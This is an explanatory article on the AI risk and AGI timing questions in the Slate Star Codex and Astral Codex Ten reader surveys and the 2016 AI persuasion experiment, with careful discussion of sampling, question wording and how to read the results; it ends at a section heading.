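# AI risk and AGI timing in the Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten reader surveys

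## Who was asked and how the surveys were run

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 until he shut it down in 2020. He has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. He writes about medicine, politics, statistics and, often, artificial intelligence. Since 2014 he has given his readers a long online questionnaire, in most years around New Year. A few of the questions have been about AI, mainly how dangerous readers think it is. The answers form a patchy record, more than a decade long, of what one audience with an early interest in AI risk has thought about it.

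That audience overlaps with the rationalist community, the network of readers and writers around the forum LessWrong and Alexander's blogs who share an interest in reasoning, forecasting and AI. Readers also gather outside the blog, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395* points them to an unofficial subreddit, a Discord server, a bulletin board and in-person meetups around the world. Alexander has never assumed that everyone who reads the blog is a rationalist. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey* (2014) asked respondents whether they identified as an "aspiring rationalist", and separately whether they were effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour), feminists or neoreactionaries.

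### How a wave works

Each edition of the survey, or wave, starts with a blog post linking to a Google form. Anyone who has ever read a post may fill it in. In Slate Star Codex's *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* (2018), Alexander encouraged occasional readers to take part without worrying about diluting the results, because he would ask how regularly they read the blog. He kept that form open from late December to mid-January and promised to remind people about once a week.

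The forms are long. In *Please Take The 2018 SSC Reader Survey*, Alexander estimated about ten minutes for each of three sections, but several commenters said they took much longer, in one case about 45 minutes for the first two. A later call for respondents on Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate of 20 to 30 minutes and offers a free year's subscription to five randomly chosen respondents. Alexander says he runs the surveys to learn who reads him and to test ideas in psychology, such as whether birth order matters, so AI is a side topic. People can skip questions or whole sections, so the total number of respondents to a survey is only an upper limit on how many answered any one question.

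Google's form software lets people change an answer but not withdraw it, so in 2019 Alexander asked anyone who clicked by accident to pick "Other" or the most boring answer available. One commenter followed this advice and left an unintended rating in the middle of the scale. This probably adds a few extra answers to the middle of every scale. Alexander also edits the survey while it is running. In 2018 he replaced a perception puzzle after 344 people had answered it, and in 2022 he added some questions halfway through, so fewer people saw them.

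He then publishes a Google chart for each question, covering everyone who answered, including people who asked for privacy. He also posts a spreadsheet of individual responses from those who agreed to share them. Percentages from the two can therefore differ slightly without either being wrong. Alexander (2019), in *SSC Survey Results 2019*, warned that Google's charts showed 13,171 participants when there had been 8,171. A commenter who checked the charts against the spreadsheet found the percentages about right (39.3% against 40.2% for the top answer to one question) but the raw counts far too high.

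The spreadsheet also leaves out some data. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, Alexander deleted email addresses, some long written answers, some sex-related questions and some political ones that could get people into trouble. He dropped the detailed ethnicity question and any country with fewer than ten respondents, rounded ages to the nearest ten years and capped incomes at $1,000,000. The rules vary by wave, and for *ACX Survey Results 2022* he rounded ages to five years and grouped incomes above $500,000. He doesn't list AI questions among the deletions in either year. For studying changes of opinion, the most serious omission is the email addresses, because without them an outsider can't follow one person from wave to wave.

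### The waves

Alexander has run at least eight general reader surveys. The respondent counts come mostly from his results posts, including Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* and *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024*. The 2018 count comes from an analysis of workplace harassment, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results* (2018), and the 2019 count comes from Slate Star Codex's *Age Gaps And Birth Order Effects* (2019).

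| Wave | When | Respondents | In the public file | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | late 2014 | missing | missing | Slate Star Codex |
| 2017 | January 2017 | about 5,500 | 5,048 | Slate Star Codex |
| 2018 | open by 25 December 2017 | 8,077 | missing | Slate Star Codex |
| 2019 | late December 2018 to mid-January 2019 | 8,171 | about 7,000 | Slate Star Codex |
| 2020 | 30 December 2019 to mid-January 2020 | 8,043 | about 7,000 | Slate Star Codex |
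| 2022 | results out by 22 January 2023 | 7,341 | about 7,000 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2024 | months missing | 5,981 | about 5,500 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2025 | early 2025 | 5,975 | about 5,500 | Astral Codex Ten |

The 2014 wave is the only one missing a total number of respondents. The closest figure is in Slate Star Codex's *2D:4D Ratio And Psychological Traits* (2015), where Alexander used finger measurements from 122 respondents. Measuring was optional and required a photocopier, so the full number was almost certainly larger. Alexander had also told readers to skip the survey if they had already taken that year's LessWrong census, a separate survey of the forum's users, and had marked there that they read his blog. The 2014 answers therefore underrepresent the readers closest to LessWrong, who had plausibly thought the most about AI.

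There is no sign of a general reader survey in 2015 or 2016, though commenters from late 2015 mention a one-off survey on gender attitudes. It is clearer that there was no general survey in 2021. In a June 2021 post, read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), Alexander wrote that he "used to do regular December surveys" and invited readers to submit their own research surveys instead. When he published the 2022 results, he pointed to the 2020 results for comparison, and in 2024 he pointed to those from 2022 and 2020.

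No wave is labelled 2023 either, but the 2022 and 2024 waves were only about a year apart if the 2024 wave ran in the usual New Year season. The 2022 results were out by late January 2023, the date of Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *ACX Survey Results 2022* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists posts up to about mid-April, contains neither a call for responses nor results for a 2026 survey, so Alexander seems to have skipped the usual season that year.

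### Who answers

In 2017 the average respondent was 30.6 years old. The median income was $57,000, but a few reported incomes of around $10 million raised the mean to $96,443. The average reported IQ was 138.5. Commenters dispute this figure every year, but Alexander defends it because it matches respondents' reported scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Not every answer is reliable, since one person reported a score of 1650 on an SAT with a maximum of 1600. Alexander published the 2017 answers on sex and education only as charts, without exact percentages. A year later he described his readers as skewing well-off, male and towards science and technology.

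The 2025 numbers support his claim. In a rough tabulation of the public file, done largely with AI-written code, 87.8% of respondents were men and 12.1% were women. A graduate or professional degree was held by 50.6%, and another 37.1% had a bachelor's degree. In the 2024 General Social Survey of American adults, 14.3% had a graduate degree.

The mean age in the same tabulation is 37.6, which is approximate because Alexander had already rounded the ages. The mean rose by seven years in the eight years since 2017. That would fit with many of the same readers staying and some younger ones joining, but also with a new audience of people in their late thirties.

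The readers lean left politically, though less uniformly than their demographics might suggest. In 2017 they averaged 4.55 on a scale from 1 (far left) to 10 (far right), with 58.9% at 4 or below, 9.1% at 5 and 31.9% at 6 or above. The 2025 tabulation instead uses party and ideology labels, with 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 3% independent and 22% something else, such as libertarian or socialist. These measures are too different to show whether readers moved left between 2017 and 2025.

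Survey respondents also differ from the people who comment. In 2017, readers who never commented averaged 4.5 on the political scale, while those who commented many times a week, only 45 of more than 5,000 respondents, averaged 6.3. In 2025, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Alexander had expected far harsher answers, based on his comment section. The surveys are therefore a much better guide to readers' opinions about AI than the arguments under his AI posts.

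### What an opt-in sample can show

All of these respondents chose to take part. Statisticians call this an opt-in sample, as opposed to a random sample, where the researcher draws names from a population and then chases them. With a random sample of 5,975 people, the usual margin of error on a percentage near 50 would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5{,}975}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. That formula covers only the luck of the draw. It has nothing to say about who reads the blog in the first place, or which of those readers will give up half an hour for a form. There is no response rate to fall back on either, since nobody knows how many people have ever read one post.

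The selection can be strong and can involve unexpected traits. In Slate Star Codex's *Fight Me, Psychologists*, Alexander reported that 71.4% of the 2,965 respondents to the 2018 survey who had exactly one sibling were the elder child. About half would be expected if birth order had no bearing on reading the blog. He found 71% again in the 2019 survey. Pollsters can reweight a sample with too many men or graduates, but few would think to correct for too many firstborns, and there may be similar skews that affect answers about AI. Still, the near-identical figure a year later suggests that the survey measures its unusual audience quite consistently.

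When Alexander ran a one-off survey through an open thread, he refused to reveal the topic beforehand because people with a stake in it would be more likely to click. The general survey is less prone to this bias, since hardly anyone will open a form with a few hundred questions just to answer one about AI. But it can't prevent the selection that happens earlier, when people who care about AI find a blog that often discusses it.

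Comparisons over time have a further problem, which is that the readership changes. Suppose Alexander asks 1,000 people to rate their worry about AI from 1 to 5. Every long-time reader answers 4, every newcomer answers 2, and nobody ever changes their mind. In the first wave there are 600 long-time readers and 400 newcomers:

$$\frac{600 \times 4 + 400 \times 2}{1000} = 3.2$$

A few years later some of the old readers have drifted off and new ones have arrived, so the form reaches 300 long-time readers and 700 newcomers:

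$$\frac{300 \times 4 + 700 \times 2}{1000} = 2.6$$

On a chart, this looks as if readers became less worried. A real change can also be hidden. If everyone in the second wave had become 0.6 points more worried, the average would have stayed at 3.2.

In 2017, people who had read the blog for more than two years averaged about 4.7 on the political scale, and those who had read it for less than a year averaged about 4.3. This gap is small enough that moving 30% of the sample from one group to the other would shift the average by only 0.12 points. The gap could well be larger on AI, because some early readers came from LessWrong, where AI was already a common topic. Where the public files allow it, comparing long-time readers only with long-time readers and newcomers only with newcomers across survey waves would account for this difference. It would still miss changes in who responds, and about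 a quarter fewer people took the survey in 2025 than in 2020.

Differences within a single wave are more reliable, as is the spread of opinion among the people who answered. A large shift between neighbouring waves on an identically worded question is decent evidence that opinion in this audience moved. The results don't measure the share of Americans, or of AI researchers, who hold a view.

### Ratings, probabilities and the AI vocabulary

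Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. In a June 2026 post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander defines it as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Mass unemployment would be a disaster but not an existential risk, so a reader can be very worried about AI and still report little concern about existential risk.

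Alexander's questions about AI risk, whose wording changed between surveys, mostly call for ratings, where the respondent picks a number between two labelled ends. In 2014, for example, Alexander asked readers to rate their interest in politics from 1 ("not interested at all") to 5 ("extremely interested"). If someone gives a 10% chance to each of many separate events, others can check whether about one in ten of them happen, but there is no comparable check for a rating of 4 out of 5. Two readers who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may also give different ratings, because one finds that chance appalling and answers 5 while the other is unconcerned and answers 2.

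An average rating therefore can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. The midpoint is also easy to misread. Alexander reminded readers in 2017 that the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3 and that of a 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, so an average of 3 out of 5 is exactly the middle of the scale, not 60%.

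## 2014 to 2017: the first AI questions and a persuasion experiment

### 2014: questions about MIRI

In his first reader survey, Alexander asked about AI only through three questions about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early research group working on the risks of advanced AI. He put them in the charity section.

On that 2014 form, Slate Star Codex readers rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a statement that MIRI's "mathematical research relevant to friendly self-improving artificial intelligence" was very important. "Friendly" here means roughly that the AI would aim for what is good for humans, and "self-improving" that it could redesign itself to become more capable. They used the same scale to rate whether MIRI was well run and pursued its goals effectively, regardless of whether they shared those goals. Alexander also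 asked how much money they had given in the past year to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that taught workshops on reasoning. He didn't ask when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was.

A reader's rating of the mission doesn't directly measure their fear of AI. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% might still think the research very important because the stakes are so high, while someone much more worried might give it a 2 because they don't expect mathematics to help. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) described the institute's core goal as creating a field of research on the technical side of the problem, and acknowledged forecasting and political challenges too. A reader who thought politics was the hard part had no good way to say so in the survey.

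Asking about competence separately made sense because Alexander had been arguing about it with critics only weeks earlier. In Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), he quoted a critic with a physics PhD and a job in machine learning who had read some of the institute's earlier technical documents and was unimpressed. That critic could have agreed with the mission statement and still given MIRI a 1 for effectiveness.

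Alexander took a year to publish anything from the survey. Slate Star Codex's *2014 SSC Survey Results* (2015) reports that 649 people responded, a total missing from the table of waves above. Alexander called them readers "who were not Less Wrongers" because he had told people who took the LessWrong census to skip the form. LessWrong users who had missed the census could still take part, however, and Alexander still asked respondents whether they identified with that community.

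The missing census-takers matter especially for the MIRI questions, because LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also co-founded the institute. An average from the remaining 649 respondents would likely understate support among the blog's readers. Alexander found that the two groups looked much alike in demographics, IQ and choice of profession, so reweighting the 649 by age or profession wouldn't fix this. An analyst would have to add back the census-takers who read the blog. The census drew 1,503 respondents in all, according to *2014 Survey Results*.

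In the results post, Alexander doesn't report the answers to any of the three MIRI questions, though he gives an average for politics (4.6 out of 10) and says that 7% of respondents identified as effective altruists. He linked a data file, with ages and locations removed, that should contain the ratings. The donation answers would need some care, since a single outlier raised the mean gift to all charities from $1,700 to $30,000.

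### 2016: can an essay change readers' minds?

Two years later, Alexander had drafted an essay on AI risk and wanted to check whether it was better than the existing ones before promoting it. In September 2016 he asked his readers to take part in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, which was separate from the reader surveys but drew on the same audience and covered AI in far more detail. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. Participants could stop reading when they got bored, because holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive.

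Alexander assigned the essays by the last digit of each person's birth date, which should be unrelated to their opinion of AI. According to his Slate Star Codex post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, people with a 0 or 1 read *The AI Revolution*, from the blog Wait But Why. Those with a 2 or 3 read his own draft of questions and answers on superintelligence, those with a 4 or 5 read an essay by Lyle Cantor, and those with a 6 or 7 read one by Michael Cohen. As a placebo, those with an 8 or 9 read a piece by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, which has nothing to do with AI risk.

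He removed the authors' names and hosted all five pieces on his own site. Only about 10% of participants were fairly sure who had written theirs. Of the participants, 70% finished the reading and another 22% got at least halfway.

Before looking at any results, Alexander chose as his main measure the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Only about half the participants answered the questions both before and after reading, because he worried that people who had just written down a 5 would stick to it, or would raise it because they could tell what he was hoping for. The two halves responded similarly, so he combined them.

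Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. After reading, all five groups averaged between 5 and 6, close to the midpoint of 5.5. Alexander shows the full spread of answers only in charts. The four AI essays together beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin but did not differ significantly from one another.

He also asked about separate steps in the argument for worrying about AI. These were the average ratings, again from 1 to 10:

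| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| humans invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Every nonzero change was significant. Alexander treated the list as steps in an argument and concluded that readers most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would then become superintelligent very quickly. He added that the case for concern doesn't strictly need either claim. Readers had fewer doubts that AI would eventually become superintelligent, or that a war with it would go badly.

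### Why the ratings don't multiply

It is tempting to turn this table into a probability of doom. Take the "after" ratings for human-level AI by 2100, superintelligence within 30 years, hostility and defeat, read each as tenths, and multiply:

$$0.59 \times 0.73 \times 0.68 \times 0.71 \approx 0.21$$

But the scale starts at 1, so it is just as natural to call a 1 zero and a 10 certainty. That gives a different answer:

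$$\frac{4.9}{9} \times \frac{6.3}{9} \times \frac{5.8}{9} \times \frac{6.1}{9} \approx 0.17$$

Neither figure can be read as a probability. Alexander labelled the ends of the scale "Very unlikely" and "Very likely", and a commenter called switchnode pointed out that a 1 could mean 14%, 1% or 0.01%. This ambiguity affects many answers, because 15 to 20% of people picked a 1 or a 10 on the questions switchnode checked.

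The calculation would still be wrong even with real percentages, because averages don't show how each reader's answers combine. Suppose one reader gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Both steps average 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying each reader's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

The table also leaves out a condition in the hostility question. The full wording, which a commenter quoted under *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (Alexander, 2016), ends "given no particular efforts to avert this". Someone who expects researchers to make such efforts could answer 10 without being very worried. A few participants seem to have been in roughly that position. One commenter found four in the data who gave a 10 to human-level AI by 2100, to hostility and to human defeat, but rated their overall concern at 1 or 2.

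The question about 2100 was the closest Alexander came in these years to asking about AGI timing. The average rating of 5.7 was almost exactly halfway between "very unlikely" and "very likely" for a period of 84 years. That rating can't be converted into an expected date, and people interpreted the question differently. One participant, batmanaod, complained that "human-level AI" was badly defined, since computers had already beaten people at Go and *Jeopardy!* but couldn't set their own goals.

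### Who was already worried, and what lasted

Alexander hoped to reach complete newcomers, but only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. The other 38%, about 1,000 people, had "a little familiarity". Their concern rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 overall, which Alexander didn't consider much of a difference given the smaller group.

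People who knew more about AI risk tended to think it was more important. The correlation was 0.47, which is fairly strong on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Alexander's explanation was that people study AI risk because they already think it matters. If he is right, teaching everyone else about it wouldn't necessarily make them as concerned. The correlation also means that an average from this audience depends heavily on how many well-read enthusiasts answer.

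A month later, Alexander invited the participants to take a follow-up survey. The form at first had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which shut out half the placebo group until a commenter noticed and he fixed it. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, and he estimated that roughly two-thirds of the original effect remained. He reported that readers of every AI essay still scored significantly higher than the placebo group.

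Cantor's essay had lost much more ground than the others, which Alexander attributed to noise. Another commenter, Sonata Green, objected that Cantor's group was now further from the other AI essay groups than from the placebo group, and asked how the larger gap could be noise if the smaller one was a real effect. Alexander didn't answer. The groups were similar in size, so either Cantor's readers really did fall back further or their remaining lead over the placebo group is doubtful too.

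### Were readers just being polite?

In the comments on the Slate Star Codex results post, suntzuanime argued that participants could easily tell an AI essay from the placebo, and that some might have raised their ratings out of politeness. Alexander replied that he kept hearing from placebo readers who were puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI. He added that half of the sample had given no earlier rating, so they had nothing to raise. Suntzuanime still objected that people may be more willing to endorse a view while someone they like is arguing for it, whether or not they had rated it before, and asked if the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment.

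The objection has support from one participant, sconn, who admitted to feeling obliged to show some increase, so as not to seem "unacceptably unswayed by argument". The placebo group is only a partial check on this. Those readers liked Alexander too, but they had no argument in front of them that they might feel obliged to agree with. Several had also guessed that they were the control group, and one of them just repeated half-remembered answers from the first round.

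The follow-up is better evidence, since at least one respondent, sconn, had forgotten their earlier answers by then. Alexander hoped to ask again after a year, when people might have forgotten even which essay they had read. Politeness probably explains some of the 0.5 points. It could also explain the part that lasted a month, but less easily.

Another commenter, danielfrank, counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a loss of 35%. He suggested that people who disliked the subject might have dropped out, and that the essays might have persuaded nobody. Alexander answered that the 0.5-point rise came from ratings made on the same day, before anyone could skip the follow-up. He was right, but this doesn't support his claim that two-thirds of the effect lasted. If unconvinced readers were less likely to come back, that share is too high. It would help to compare the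 first-day ratings of those who returned and those who didn't, but Alexander doesn't report this comparison.

A third explanation is that the arguments hardly mattered. Four different essays had about the same effect, so a commenter, Salem, suggested that reading anything about AI risk brings it to mind. The placebo can't rule this out, because it wasn't about AI. An essay that mentioned the risk constantly without arguing for it would have been a better test.

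In the comments, PedroS calculated that between 61.9% and 64.3% of the people who read each AI essay became more concerned, against 50.4% of those who read the placebo. These figures need caution. It would be odd if half of the placebo group grew more worried about AI after reading an essay on simulations. The shares also fit badly with an average rise of 0.5, because one-point increases alone would produce a slightly larger average, and Alexander mentions people who jumped by three points or more. PedroS didn't explain how he handled participants with no first rating, which may have distorted the shares. If the distortion was equal across groups, the gap of 12 to 14 percentage points between the AI essays and the placebo could still be informative.

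### 2017: superintelligence next to bioterrorism

Alexander returned to the general reader survey in January 2017 and asked how concerned people were about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He asked the same about bioterrorism in the question just before. Both questions appeared among others on psychology, such as whether people think in words and how clearly they can picture things.

The 2017 question named superintelligence, which removed an ambiguity from the year before. One programmer who tried the 2016 experiment couldn't honestly answer its question about "AI risk" with either a low or a high rating, because he worried about people relying on flawed software but much less about a machine takeover. He could have given a low rating on the 2017 question. Because the wording changed, a difference between the 2016 and 2017 averages wouldn't show that anyone had changed their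 mind.

Asking about bioterrorism as well was useful because some people rate every danger highly. The difference between each person's two ratings would correct for much of that tendency and show which threat they took more seriously.

The results post on Slate Star Codex shows the answers to both questions only as charts. Alexander lists averages for more than a dozen other scales, including 2.0 out of 5 for scepticism about global warming, but gives no averages or percentages for AI in the text. The first commenter, wfro, was surprised by the "middling results on AI risk". That impression of the chart could fit either mostly moderate answers or a split between worried and unworried readers. The individual answers should be in the public file.

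Some of those respondents had probably read one of the AI essays a few months earlier, but this can't have shifted the average much. Even if all 3,627 participants in the experiment had taken the survey, and the 0.3-point increase that remained after a month had lasted until January, the average would have risen by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Alexander also paid 100 people in the United States and Britain to fill in a slightly edited version of the survey through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He compared them with his readers on politics, happiness, mental illness and annoyance at clothing tags, but gave no figure for AI. He published the workers' answers as a separate file, so if their version kept the AI question, it is still possible to check whether his readers were unusually worried about AI. With 100 people, though, the margin of error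 on a percentage near 50 would be about 10 points even in a random sample.

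## 2018 to 2026: opinion on existential risk from AI

Readers' opinions about AI are much harder to track after 2017. Alexander ran six more surveys, but the wording of an AI question is available for only two of them and a result for only one. In 2022 he asked for the percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity. In 2025 he asked for an opinion on existential risk from AI, and the answers were spread widely over a five-point scale.

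The table also shows which waves came before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "Missing" means the wording or figure isn't available, so Alexander may still have asked about AI in those years.

| Wave | ChatGPT's release | AI question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | before | missing | missing |
| 2019 | before | missing | missing |
| 2020 | before | none among the basic questions; research questions missing | missing |
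| 2022 | probably after | percentage chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100 | missing |
| 2024 | after | missing | missing |
| 2025 | after | opinion on existential risk from AI, 1 to 5; end labels missing | 13%, 22%, 22%, 26%, 17% |

### 2018 to 2020: AI leaves the basic questions

Alexander's results posts for 2019 and 2020 contain no AI figures, and there is no general results post for 2018. Part of an undated Slate Star Codex questionnaire is available, and it is almost certainly from 2020 because it includes a question about the Democratic primary. On its first page, Alexander asked about climate change, immigration, the minimum wage and basic income, but not about AI. He also asked how clearly people could picture things in their minds. In the 2017 survey, that question was in the same part as questions about superintelligence and bioterrorism, neither of which is on this page.

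Alexander told readers that these were "the most important questions on the survey" and that anyone who was exhausted could stop there. A second page of research questions followed, which may have included some about AI. People who stopped there still had to submit the form from that page, but he told them to leave its questions blank, so any AI question on it would have had fewer answers.

Slate Star Codex's *Please Take The 2020 SSC Survey!* (2019) says that the first part of the survey has the same basic questions as previous years. This is weak evidence that the 2018 and 2019 surveys had no basic question on AI either. The statement can't be literally true of every previous year, because the surveys included questions about MIRI in 2014 and superintelligence in 2017.

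### 2022: a percentage instead of a rating

In 2022, Alexander asked for "the percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100", which he called a "prediction question". It appears near the end of a list of more than 90 research questions in Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results*. The list has no other question about AI risk and none about when AGI will arrive, though Alexander removed some questions before publishing it.

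A percentage has a definite meaning, so these answers could in principle be compared with forecasts from other groups, though the comparison would need care. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 should answer close to zero, however dangerous they think it will be. What counts as destroying humanity is also unclear. If AI permanently took control of the world but left people alive, many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe, but a respondent could reasonably leave it out of their percentage.

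Alexander gives no average or median in his results post on Astral Codex Ten. Google's results page may not help much either. Under the 2019 results, commenter Douglas Knight told Alexander that the page only listed answers to free-answer questions, such as age, in order of popularity, without counts. If readers typed in their own percentages in 2022, an analyst would have to calculate the median from the public file of about 7,000 people's responses.

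The choice between mean and median could matter a lot here. Suppose 96 out of 100 readers answer 5% and the other four answer 100%, whether seriously or as a joke. The median is 5%, but the mean is

$$\frac{96 \times 5 + 4 \times 100}{100} = 8.8\%.$$

Alexander calls the share of people who will agree to almost anything in a survey "Lizardman's Constant", which he puts at about 4%. In 2019, 6.3% of his respondents claimed to be enlightened in the literal Buddhist sense. He thought the constant alone could not explain that many, and asked them what enlightenment was like.

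The opening date of the 2022 survey is missing. If Alexander ran it around New Year, as usual, most people answered it a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Even if the median were known, there would be no earlier percentage from these readers to compare it with.

### 2025: readers all over the scale

In the 2025 survey, Alexander returned to a rating question, "How would you describe your opinion on existential risk from AI?" According to *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, he planned to keep the form open until about 5 January, a little over two years after ChatGPT's release.

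The result comes from the same rough tabulation of the public file as the 2025 figures on age and education. From least to most worried, readers split 13%, 22%, 22%, 26% and 17%. The analyst left out people who had skipped the question. The average is

$$1(0.13) + 2(0.22) + 3(0.22) + 4(0.26) + 5(0.17) = 3.12,$$

just above the midpoint of 3. On these labels, 43% of readers were on the worried side and 35% on the unworried side.

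The average doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. If they had picked numbers at random, each option would have received about 20%, and the real distribution was not very far from that. Respondents in the same wave agreed much more strongly about Donald Trump, also a divisive subject. Only 7.4% gave him a favourable rating of 4 or 5, according to Astral Codex Ten.

About 475 of the 5,975 respondents are missing from the public file because they didn't agree to share their answers. Including them couldn't change the average much. Assuming everyone answered the question, the average would rise to 3.27 if all 475 chose 5 and fall to 2.95 if they all chose 1.

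The 22% in the middle are harder to interpret. In the 2020 survey, a commenter called nkurz picked the middle of the immigration scale because he averaged his different opinions on legal and illegal immigration. Someone could do the same with AI, for instance if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely but would be so bad that it deserved a great deal of attention. Alexander's question doesn't specify whether it's about how likely the risk is, how bad it would be or how much anyone should do about it.

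Scott Alexander deliberately keeps his questions short. When readers asked him to clarify the question about their country in the 2020 survey, he replied that covering every edge case would turn it into 20 questions, so he preferred to ask the basic version and let people use their judgment. That seems sensible for a survey this long.

### Which end meant worry?

A more basic problem with the 2025 result is that its labels aren't Alexander's. The analyst borrowed them from the General Social Survey to compare the two surveys. One version of the tabulation labels a 3 "neutral", and the other labels it "moderately worried". The second version counts 65% of readers as at least moderately worried, although the answers are the same in both.

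The analyst also assumed, reasonably, that 5 was the worried end, but Alexander's scales don't all run in the same direction. On the 2020 form, the climate question had almost the same wording as the 2025 AI question ("How would you describe your opinion on anthropogenic climate change?"), and its scale ran from "Requires strong action" at the low end to "Does not require action" at the high end. If Alexander copied that format for AI, then 1 was the worried end and the result has to be flipped. Average worry would be 2.88 instead of 3.12, with 35% of readers on the worried side and 43% on the unworried side.

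The 2025 numbers don't show which side was larger. In either case, they support the conclusion that readers were divided and on average close to the middle.

Anyone with the public 2025 file could probably work out whether 5 meant worry. In 2020 and 2022, Alexander asked people whether they identified with LessWrong or effective altruism, two communities where concern about AI risk is common. If the 2025 file has those answers too, it would be possible to check whether members of these groups gave higher or lower ratings than everyone else. Higher ratings would be good evidence that 5 meant worry, though the original form would be better evidence.

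Respondents can also make mistakes on a scale that runs in an unexpected direction. In the comments on the 2020 results on Slate Star Codex, one respondent said that, while using a phone, they had chosen the opposite extreme from the one they meant. Another commenter guessed that this was the question about suicide, because several people had complained that its options were in the wrong order.

### Why the American public looked more worried

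The tabulation also appears to show that ordinary Americans worry about AI more than Alexander's readers do. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 68% of Americans were worried (40% somewhat and 28% extremely), compared with at most 43% of readers. Only 15% of Americans chose one of the two low-worry answers. This would be very surprising, given how long the blog has discussed AI risk, and it surprised the analyst too.

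The results differ because the two surveys asked about different things. The American question was about being "worried that AI will take over many jobs done by humans". A translator who expects to lose her job to AI, but has never thought it might kill anyone, could answer "extremely worried" to that question and choose the lowest rating on Alexander's. The gap of at least 25 points therefore can't show which group is more afraid of an AI catastrophe.

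The samples differ too. The American survey put its question to only part of its sample of U.S. adults, and about 1,500 people answered. Alexander's respondents come from many countries and chose to take part. Even if the samples matched perfectly, questions this different could produce very different answers.

The only hint of how much readers worry about jobs, as opposed to existential risk, comes from 2020. When Alexander asked whom they would support in the Democratic primary, 26% chose Andrew Yang, who was at 4% in national polls according to a comparison by the commenter nkurz. Yang had made automation a central theme of his campaign and proposed a basic income in response. His popularity may reflect worry about jobs, but readers could have liked him for other reasons. Another commenter thought that a technocrat with a plan for basic income was on "home turf" at the blog. As nkurz pointed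 out, the polls also covered likely Democratic voters, while anyone could answer Alexander's question.

### Is there a trend?

No two waves are known to have used the same AI question. In 2017 Alexander asked how concerned people were about superintelligent AI, in 2022 he asked for a probability, and in 2025 he asked for an opinion on existential risk. These differences rule out a valid calculation of change, even if the missing results for 2017 and 2022 were found. A reader who rated their concern at 3 in 2017, answered 5% in 2022 and chose 4 in 2025 may have held the same view throughout.

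The 2024 and 2025 surveys offer the best chance of a real comparison. Alexander repeated some questions in both, and he reports that favourable ratings of Trump rose from 4.3% to 7.4%. The share of respondents who said they had ever had long COVID rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 3.6% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025. He reports no such comparison for AI, either in these highlights or in the 2024 results on Astral Codex Ten. If he also asked the 2025 question in 2024, the two public files would show whether the answers changed.

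They would only pick up a fairly clear change. Each file has about 5,500 people, so for a share near 43% in both years, the margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{5{,}500} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{5{,}500}} \approx 0.019$$

if both were random samples. A shift of one percentage point would mean very little. Shifts larger than about two points would be worth looking into, but could still come from a change in who took the survey.

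Comparing the 2024 and 2025 surveys also couldn't show how opinion changed after ChatGPT's release, since both came later. That would require a matching question from 2020 or earlier, most likely among the missing research questions. If found, it would allow a before-and-after comparison, but it couldn't show that ChatGPT caused any difference, because readers also saw plenty of other AI news in those years and the blog moved to a new site.

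No one has published a breakdown of the AI answers from 2018 onwards by age, politics, profession or length of readership. Producing at least part of one for 2025 should be fairly easy, because the public file includes each person's AI ratings, rounded age, education, work status and political views. Because the answers are so spread out, a breakdown could be more informative than the average. It might show, for example, that older and younger readers disagree, or that readers within every group are divided.

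No newer survey appears to have replaced the 2025 result, which was nearly two years old by December 2026. The list of 2026 posts on Astral Codex Ten up to April includes *Every Debate On Pausing AI* and a photo essay from a protest by the campaign group PauseAI, but no reader poll on AI. Alexander could have run one later in the year.

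## Expected dates and probabilities: what related surveys recorded

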